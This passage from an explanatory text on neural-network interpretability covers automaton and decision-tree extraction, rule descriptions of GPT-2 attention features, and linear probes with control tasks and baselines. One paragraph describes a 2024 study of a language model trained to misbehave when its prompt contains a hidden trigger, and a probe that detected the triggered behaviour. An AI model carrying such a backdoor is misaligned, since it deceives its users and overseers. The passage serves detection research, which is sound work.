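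$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

random trees and looks for a disagreement. Suppose the proposed automaton is wrong on more than a share ε of trees. The chance that all n(i) samples miss this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁱ⁾, which is less than δ/2ⁱ. Over all the queries, these chances add up to no more than δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the first check needs 74 trees, and there is at most a 5% chance that the program ever accepts an automaton that is wrong on more than 5% of trees.

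Like TREPAC's guarantee, this one holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. It also allows rare errors. If the automaton and the network give different outputs for one tree in a thousand, 74 samples have only about a 7% chance of including such a tree.

The 2021 method runs the network only on well-matched strings and records all others as rejected, so its random check can't detect when the network accepts ill-matched strings. When da Silva and Yovine applied this version to a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, they extracted a two-state tree automaton and exactly the right grammar. But when they also ran the transformer on the 78 ill-matched cases that came up during extraction, it accepted 33.

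They then used the transformer's real answers for ill-matched strings. The automaton grew to 53 states, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 ill-matched strings the algorithm tried. Because the algorithm chose which strings to try, this is not an error rate for typical strings. It shows that the transformer had not learned to check brackets reliably, although the two-state automaton suggested that it had. The restricted version gave an equally compact result for an artificial program that accepts every string.

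### Turning a network into an exact tree

Automaton extraction can go wrong because it generalises from the strings tested. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes RENTT, which avoids this by calculating a decision tree directly from the network's weights. The method is exact for networks with piecewise linear activation functions. With the most common of these, ReLU, a unit is off and outputs zero when its total input is negative, and is on when the total is positive.

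Once it is known which units are on, nothing in the network is non-linear any more, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The list of which units are on is called the *activation pattern*. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, whose totals are x and −x, and adds their outputs. It computes the size of x without its sign. Its tree first asks whether x is above zero and then whether −x is above zero:

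| First unit | Second unit | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x is positive | x |
| Off | On | x is negative | −x |
| Off | Off | x is zero | 0 |
| On | On | Never | – |

In larger networks, the tree has one level of questions for each unit. The questions about later layers depend on which earlier units were on, so RENTT calculates a combined set of weights for each path:

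$$D_0 = W_0, \qquad D_i = W_i A_i D_{i-1}$$

$W_i$ contains the weights leading out of layer $i$, and $A_i$ keeps the outputs of units that are on and removes the others. Each question is whether one of the resulting weighted sums is above zero.

Each added hidden unit can double the number of branches. Five units give up to 32 activation patterns, and twelve give up to 4,096. Monke and colleagues used networks with up to 96 hidden units in their feature-importance experiments, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ patterns.

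RENTT keeps the tree manageable by running a set of examples through the network and building only the branches they use. Monke and colleagues estimate from fitted growth rates that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. However, the tree is exact only for activation patterns that occurred in the examples. If a new input produces a different pattern, the tree has no path for it until one is added from the original network. The tree can therefore fail on the unfamiliar inputs that would best show whether the network relies on a general rule or on memory.

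Unlike TREPAN, RENTT can produce different trees for two networks that give the same answers. Suppose the deriving network from the A-B-C example has one unit that is on only when both A and "If A then B" are present, and another that combines the first unit's output with "If B then C". The first test in its tree is whether B follows. If the table network has one unit for each stored question, the tests in its tree are whether the input matches the first stored question, then the second, and so on. Every network of this kind has an exact tree, so any evidence of reasoning has to come from what the tests mean, not from the existence of the tree.

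This is hard to tell in a trained network, because each question can involve every input, with a different weight for each, and a path through the 96-unit network has at least 96 such questions. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are too complex to understand, so they summarise them by calculating how strongly each input affects the output. Those figures are exact for a given activation pattern but leave out the intermediate steps.

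A description of a network can be exact, small and readable all at once only when the network does something simple. The two-state automaton for the bracket transformer was readable but left out most of the transformer's mistakes. The 53-state version included many of them but came with 259 grammar rules, most of which were duplicated or unreachable. RENTT's trees are exact where they have branches, but a person may learn no more from reading one than from reading the network's weights.

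RENTT's released code covers only fully connected networks, although the theory extends to recurrent and convolutional ones. The theory does not cover attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A network with attention therefore remains nonlinear even after fixing which units are on.

### Rules for parts of a transformer

Another way to keep rules readable is to describe one small part of a model at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to express a list of numbers as a sum of a few *features* from a large collection. A feature might be active when the text mentions a Canadian city.

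The rules predict when a feature in a head's output will be active, based on the features that go into the head. They come in three types:

- A *skip-gram rule* needs one feature at an earlier token and another at the current token. A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An *absence rule* describes something that suppresses the output. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" no longer promotes "English".
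- A *counting rule* depends on how often something appears, or on whether it appears more often than something else.

The head's weights show how strongly each pair of input features attracts attention and whether the earlier feature raises or lowers the output. The program uses these scores to choose and rank up to 10,000 candidate pairs. It predicts that the output feature is active if any of the chosen pairs is present.

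The researchers tested 100 features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 passages that activated it most strongly and 100 random passages that did not activate it. They built the rules from half of these passages and tested them on the other half. They measured *precision*, the share of predicted activations that were real, and *recall*, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but in later layers features needed more rules, and the rules performed worse.

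This test is easier than predicting activations in ordinary text because it leaves out weak activations and half of its passages activate the feature. Most features are rarely active in ordinary text, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the predicted activations there.

Absence rules were common. One feature responded to the end of web addresses but was weaker when "twitter" appeared. When the researchers added suppressing words like this to passages, each extra copy further lowered the activation of first-layer features, which is direct evidence that the suppression is real. The paper gives different figures for the share of features with a possible suppressor, including over a quarter, over a third and a majority. Someone who looks only at passages that activate a feature would easily miss such rules. The researchers also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature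 that grew stronger as the word "games" was repeated.

These rules describe the model's internal workings more directly than a decision tree fitted to its answers. But each rule covers only one feature of one attention head, and often depends on other features that have no readable description. The rules also leave out the MLPs. Together, they do not yet explain how GPT-2 reaches an answer, let alone how it reasons.

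### Simplified models on new kinds of input

People who use a simplified model to understand a network also hope the model will predict what the network does in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it does in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using two-layer transformers trained to complete strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

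The researchers then simplified only the attention in the second layer. In one version, they reduced the numbers that determine attention to their four most important dimensions. The simplified transformer made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on new ones, where the original still got almost everything right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original network generalised.

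A different simplification, which made each token attend only to the earlier token with the highest score, had the opposite effect. This version matched the original well on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. So a simplified model can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input and differ from it on another, and it can make a network look better or worse than it is.

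The versions with fewer dimensions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified transformer failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java code. The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require precise tracking, than for spaces and common keywords. For repeated names, simplifying one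 head that appeared to copy words from earlier in the text cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

Building the simplified model from more varied inputs might narrow these gaps but would not necessarily close them. The simplification removes features that account for too little of the variation in the hidden states, and such features can still matter a great deal on new inputs.

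## Linear probes: reading a layer with a simple classifier

Probing has a narrower goal than rule extraction, which aims to describe everything that a network, or one of its parts, does. A researcher picks one property of the input and one layer, then trains a probe to predict the property from that layer's hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to monitor image networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

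### Training a probe without changing the network

Alain and Bengio started with the task the network itself had learned, such as naming the object in a photograph. They ran the network on labelled pictures, took the hidden state $h_k$ at layer $k$, and fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

$W$ holds one row of weights for each class, and $b$ holds one constant for each class. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus the constant for that class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. Comparing the probes' errors from layer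 to layer shows where the classes become easy to separate.

This training problem is *convex*, meaning the loss, plotted against $W$ and $b$, forms a single bowl with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Two people who probe the same layer with the same data should therefore reach the same lowest loss, so a difference between two layers is not due to luck in training. A probe with its own hidden layers has no such guarantee, which is why Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

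Training the probe must also not change the network. Networks learn from *gradients*, numbers that give the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Training software calculates them starting at the output and working back through every layer. If the probe's gradients continued into the network, training would change the network to suit the probe, and the probe would measure an effect it had caused. Alain and Bengio block the gradients where the probe attaches. If the network is already trained, it is simpler to save its hidden states and train the probe on those. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, saving the hidden states also let Alain and Bengio process about 6,000 pictures per second instead of 100.

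### Less information but better scores

In the image networks they studied, probes on later layers usually did better than probes on earlier ones. This looks odd in view of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Each layer is computed only from the output of the layers before it, so later layers cannot contain more information than earlier ones about the picture or about whether it shows a lion. The answer to that question is at most one bit, which was already in the pixels.

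Alain and Bengio explain that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. They print a photograph of a lion next to the same image as raw computer code. The code contains more information, but a person in danger could use only the photograph.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. It depends on a set V of predictors that someone is able to use:

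$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach without access to X, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the decrypted text, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text. When V contains only linear probes, the difference is how much the best probe lowers cross-entropy compared with predicting from class frequencies alone. So a linear probe measures how much information a linear classifier can use, which may be much less than the layer contains.

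### A worked example: exclusive or

*Exclusive or* (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It is the odd-number task from the previous section, with strings of just two symbols. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, show a small network that solves it with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

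| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule on the inputs outputs "true" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero. To get the two middle rows right, it needs $w_2 + b > 0$ and $w_1 + b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. To get the first and last rows right, it needs $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no linear rule gets more than three of the four cases right. On the hidden layer, $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals XOR in every case, so a linear probe there can classify all four correctly.

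If the four cases are equally common, the inputs contain one bit of information about XOR, but a linear probe on the inputs can use none of it. The probe reaches its lowest cross-entropy by giving every case a probability of one half, which it could do without the inputs. A linear probe on the hidden layer can use the whole bit, even though that layer contains only 1.5 of the 2 bits of information about the inputs, because it has the same values for the two middle rows.

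The example also helps in choosing what to probe for. In the A-B-C puzzle, a linear probe can compute B from a hidden state that only records the premises, but it can't compute XOR from a state that only records the inputs. So if a linear probe reads XOR from a layer, a non-linear step must have come before the probe.

### What the first probes found

ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio placed a probe at the input and after each of its 16 blocks of layers. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel, a grid of numbers covering the whole picture, to a single number.

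| Place in ResNet-50 | Numbers given to the probe | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by 0.01. Training rewards only the last layer for making the classes separable, so it does not directly require the error to fall at earlier layers. Alain and Bengio regard the steady improvement across layers as a by-product that they could not fully explain.

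Part of the trend comes from the set-up, because later probes received more numbers. A probe that receives only three numbers for a whole photograph has almost no information with which to classify it. But the error also fell within each group of blocks of equal width, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 over blocks 8 to 13. In a second network, Inception v3, each probe received 1,000 randomly chosen numbers, and the error again fell gradually with depth.

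Probes also revealed a fault that was not visible in the network's score. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to recognise handwritten digits. Probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, although its weights were not zero.

Falling probe error does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network with random weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The probe error still fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU step.

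XOR shows how this can happen. Suppose its two inputs pass through a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights. The layer will almost certainly map the four cases to points that do not lie in one plane, so a linear probe can separate them according to XOR or any other labelling. The layer performs the non-linear step that the probe needs, but nobody trained the network to do this, and the step has no special connection to XOR.

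A good probe score alone therefore does not show that a network *learned* to represent a property; researchers also need the same probe's score on an untrained copy. Belinkov lists several studies of language networks that made this comparison and found that probes could extract a good deal of information from random features. If a probe scores 92% on the trained network and 90% on the untrained one, training has added little that the probe can detect. Barez and colleagues recommend the comparison as a routine baseline. The comparison does not show how much a probe learns from its own training examples, which researchers measure with control tasks that have arbitrary labels.

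### From the right answer to any property

Alain and Bengio pointed out that a researcher can train a probe on any labels, not just the network's own classes, to find out whether information about the labeled factor is present at a given place in the network.

Researchers who studied language were already doing this. According to Belinkov, the first such studies were probably two from 2015, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. They predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the lists of numbers that represent single words. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed the hidden states of a translation network for grammatical properties. Older translation systems had grammar built in, and the three researchers wanted to know how much grammar the network had learned without being given any.

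Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, went further and used probes to compare two possible procedures. They trained recurrent networks to calculate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. There are at least two ways to do this:

- The *recursive* strategy works out each pair of brackets separately and stores unfinished results for later. After reading the 3, it holds −1, the value of 2 − 3.
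- The *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. After reading the 3, it holds 6, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues calculated the value each strategy should hold after every symbol, then trained linear probes to predict both series of values from the best network's hidden states. They chose linear probes so that the probes would read out the values rather than compute them. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in training, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the network should add or subtract next, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

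This is better evidence than a single high score, because both strategies lead to the same answer and the probes used the same hidden states. The two series share some values, including the first and the last, so the figure of 0.52 does not mean that the network half follows the recursive strategy. The fit with the cumulative strategy was also imperfect. The probe's predictions drifted with every symbol, while a running total changes only when a number arrives. The probes also did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, which should be easy for a running total. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network follows the cumulative strategy only approximately. But the probes show only that something close to a running total can be decoded from the hidden states, not that the network uses it.

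The last layer may not be the best one to probe when the label is something other than the network's own answer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) probed language models for whether a statement is true, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. A likely reason is that a language model's last layers have to choose the next token, which may not depend on whether the statement is true, while ResNet-50's last layers have to separate the same classes that the probe predicts.

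### Logistic regression and difference of means

Most probes on language models now test a yes-or-no property. *Logistic regression* is the two-class version of Alain and Bengio's formula. It learns a list of weights *w*, called the probe's *direction*, and converts the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability. A *difference-of-means* probe needs no training. It averages the hidden states of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the result as its direction:

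$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the two methods give different directions. As a made-up example of why this happens, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it and a false one subtracts (1, 0). A second, unrelated feature adds or subtracts (2, 2).

| Statement | Second feature | Hidden state |
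|---|---|---|
| True | Added | (3, 2) |
| True | Subtracted | (−1, −2) |
| False | Added | (1, 2) |
| False | Subtracted | (−3, −2) |

The average hidden state is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth changes the hidden state. It classifies poorly because it uses only the first number, and no cut-off on that number gets more than three of the four statements right. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, cancels the unrelated feature and gets all four right. But moving a hidden state along (1, −1) to change its truth value would also change the unrelated feature.

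So logistic regression can detect a property that overlaps with other features, where a difference of means would get it wrong. But the difference of means is often the better guide to how the network represents the property. Marks and Tegmark also correct the difference-of-means probe for how the numbers vary together within each class. This tilts the probe's direction towards the one that logistic regression finds, which makes the probe a better classifier on data like its training data.

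In the larger LLaMA-2 language models, difference of means and logistic regression classified new kinds of statement about equally well. They differed more when Marks and Tegmark added the learned directions to a model's hidden states to make it treat false statements as true. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means had 77% of the full effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, and logistic regression had 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were nearly equal, at 58% and 55%.

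Later comparisons of logistic regression and the difference of means give mixed results. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, tested whether probes can tell rhetorical questions from real ones in two recent open models. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). On questions from Twitter, logistic regression reached about 0.85 to 0.9 and the difference of means about 0.8. On questions from Reddit, the gap was small. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook style and tested them on other styles. The two methods nearly tied except on one style, labelled "note", where the difference of means did better in all four models, by 0.07 on average.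 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression can find a better dividing line when the averages are a poor guide, because it fits all the training examples. The same flexibility may also make it adapt to peculiarities of the training text that new text lacks.

Two probes with similar scores can detect different things. Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical, and the lists from the two methods shared only about 40% of their questions. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, another trained classifier, agreed almost perfectly. A probe's label therefore describes what its trainer was looking for, and several different directions in the hidden states may fit that label.

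Sometimes a probe works because almost any direction in the hidden states would separate the two groups. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model trained to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a trigger. The probe used the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and those answered "no". None of these prompts contained the trigger, yet the probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger changes the hidden states so much that many directions would detect it. The probe is therefore useful for detecting the behaviour but gives little insight into how the model represents danger.

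*How Context Shapes Truth* also tested probes with hidden layers. These did worse than the linear probes, even though they can imitate any linear rule. The information was evidently there, so the problem must lie in the training of the non-linear probes. Non-linear probes can read properties stored in a non-linear form, such as XOR from its raw inputs, which linear probes cannot. But the probe is then performing the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

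### Probes that read many tokens

A transformer has a hidden state for every token, so researchers must also choose which ones to read. In most language models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole text. Marks and Tegmark read the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, after finding that swapping the hidden state there changed the model's judgement of the statement.

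The alternative is to combine tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest version, which averages a linear probe's score over all *n* tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Averaging across tokens helps when every token carries a little of the signal, but it dilutes a signal that only a few carry. If one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. Yao and colleagues found that their trained probes did no better with averaged hidden states than with the last token's, and that averaging made the results on the Reddit questions less stable.

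An *attention probe* learns which tokens to read. It has two lists of weights, *q* for how much a token counts and *v* for what the token contributes:

$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot h_i}}$$

If the one important token has $q \cdot h_j = 10$ and all others have 0, it gets about 96% of the attention, and the probe's score is about 9.6 instead of 0.01. An attention probe can therefore find a signal whose position changes from text to text, which a probe on a fixed token would miss. The advantage shrinks in very long texts. With 100,000 tokens, the same token gets only 18% of the attention and the score drops to 1.8. Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, dealt with this by using the highest token score instead of the weighted average. Google now uses probes based on this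 work in Gemini.

The difference can be large. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while the model was still writing its reasoning. An attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%, only slightly better than chance. The paper trained both with the same settings, which may have suited the linear probe less well. As a check, it trained an attention probe on random labels, and that probe predicted the model's answers at chance level. This does little to rule out that the successful probe computed some answers itself, because a probe trained on random labels wouldn't be expected to predict real ones anyway.

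That possibility matters more for tests of reasoning than for alarms. Suppose a model's hidden states record A at one token and "If A then B" at another, but the model never brings them together. Any probe that combines tokens, even by simple averaging, can add up the two signals and predict B. A linear probe on a single token can do this only if attention has already carried both premises to that token. The single-token probe misses more, but when it succeeds, the network has at least gathered the premises in one place.

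## Ruling out what the probe learns itself and what the data give away

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The probe may have made the inference itself, for instance by inferring B from A and "If A then B" when the network never did. Or the labels may correlate with something superficial, such as the format of the questions, and the probe may have learned to detect that instead.

### Control tasks and selectivity

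Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for part-of-speech tags, a set of 45 labels such as "singular noun". They also gave each probe a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

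*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so its extra power helped almost entirely with memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that power and lowered the score on the real task by only 0.1 points. Such probes are usually restrained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

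Low selectivity is a warning that the probe had the capacity to learn the task by itself. But a probe that could memorise a word's tag may not need to if the hidden state already makes the tag easy to read, so a selectivity of 26 does not mean that the network contributed 26 points and the probe the rest.

The probes also made different errors. The one with 1,000 hidden units often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected a name and an ending in -s separately and combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. In a test of reasoning, a probe could likewise combine two premises itself.

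Control tasks do not fully protect against a probe that makes the deduction itself, because they measure memorising, and a deduction can require very little memorising. Suppose a hidden state only records which of ten premises are present, including A and "If A then B". There are 1,024 combinations. If each combination has an arbitrary yes-or-no label, a linear probe will usually get no more than about two thirds of them right. But it can predict B perfectly by adding two numbers. Its selectivity would exceed 30 points, even though the probe made the deduction. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

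### Measuring how much the probe has to learn

A probe's accuracy doesn't reflect how many examples it needed or how complex it had to become. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both by treating probing as data transmission. A sender has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states, the sender needs fewer bits.

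In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block, both sides assume that all K labels are equally likely. They then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i+1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

S is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that a probe trained on those labels assigns to the next block's correct labels.

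Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If one task is so regular that a probe trained on those 100 examples already gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, for a total of about 237. On another task, the probe is still at chance after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500. The second block then takes 400 bits, and the total is about 576. The final probes are equally good, but the second had to learn much more from its training examples.

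The other method charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i, w)}\Big]$$

Here $q_0$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $w$ that both sides agreed on beforehand, and $q$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the change in the weights, and the second is the code length for the labels $y_i$ given the hidden states $x_i$.

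Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's context-free word representations, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones, so the arbitrary tags seemed better represented when judged by accuracy. But the block method used 173 kilobits to encode the real tags and 302 to encode the arbitrary ones. On the first contextual layer, it used 96 and 515. When training could remove unneeded units, the probe on that layer kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

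Description length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings on the word representations, accuracy ranked the arbitrary task above the real one, while description length never did. But description length does not solve the problem of the ten premises either. Adding two numbers is a simple rule that a probe can learn from few examples, so B would have a short description whether or not the network had derived it.

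### Why a strong enough probe finds everything

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that a probe cannot be too powerful. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between hidden states and a property, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. Learning the task is then the same as finding the property in the hidden states.

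Their argument leads to an awkward result. Let S be a sentence, R the list of BERT's hidden states for it, and T the property. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them, and therefore

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;R) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(R)) = I(T;S)$$

Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality. The two ends are equal, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) later argued that language models are injective.

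A strong enough probe, with enough examples, can recover anything computable from the text. In the A-B-C example, it could find B in any network whose hidden states differ for each of the eight versions, including the table network and a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the network.

They also criticise control tasks. The best strategy for Hewitt and Liang's task is to memorise a lookup list, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. They instead compare a probe on the hidden states with a probe on a simplified version of them, such as fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In English, BERT's hidden states provided 0.16 bits more information about part of speech than such vectors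 did, out of a total of 3.61 bits. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later found that this comparison is almost equivalent to using control tasks, both in theory and in practice.

For tests of reasoning, the argument is a good reason to limit the probe. The question contains the information needed to derive B, and the test is meant to show whether the network has already derived it, so the probe should be too weak to derive B itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that hidden states might make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease but don't offer one. Description length and the usable information of Xu and colleagues are two such definitions. Under either, a result holds only for the kind of probe used.

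### Comparing with an untrained network

Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits already showed why a probe's score needs an untrained network as a baseline. This baseline changes the network and keeps the labels, so it complements control tasks, which change the labels instead.

The strength of a random-weight baseline depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word representations and passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the network's output reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, close to the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised all of GPT-2's weights, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The first comparison isolates what the network learned about context, and the second also includes what it learned about words.

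Li and colleagues also found a problem with selectivity. If a control task measures only the probe's own ability, accuracy on it should be about the same for any network. But when they switched from a trained GPT-2 to one with random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. Trained hidden states probably make it easier for the probe to recognise a word, which it must do before it can memorise the word's tag.

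The two checks can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues tried a method without a separate classifier. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained a list of numbers, placed before the input, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points. But on the random network it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, about the same as always choosing the most common tag, so it had learned the least by itself.

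Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing different probes on the same hidden states. A difference in selectivity between layers can come from how easy the words are to recognise. Hewitt and Liang used this to reinterpret an earlier finding about ELMo. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), which suggests that it relied more on word identity on the first layer.

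Belinkov describes a stricter baseline from work with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained networks on data in which the probed property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from these networks. A property can therefore be decodable from a network even when it was no use for the task the network was trained on.

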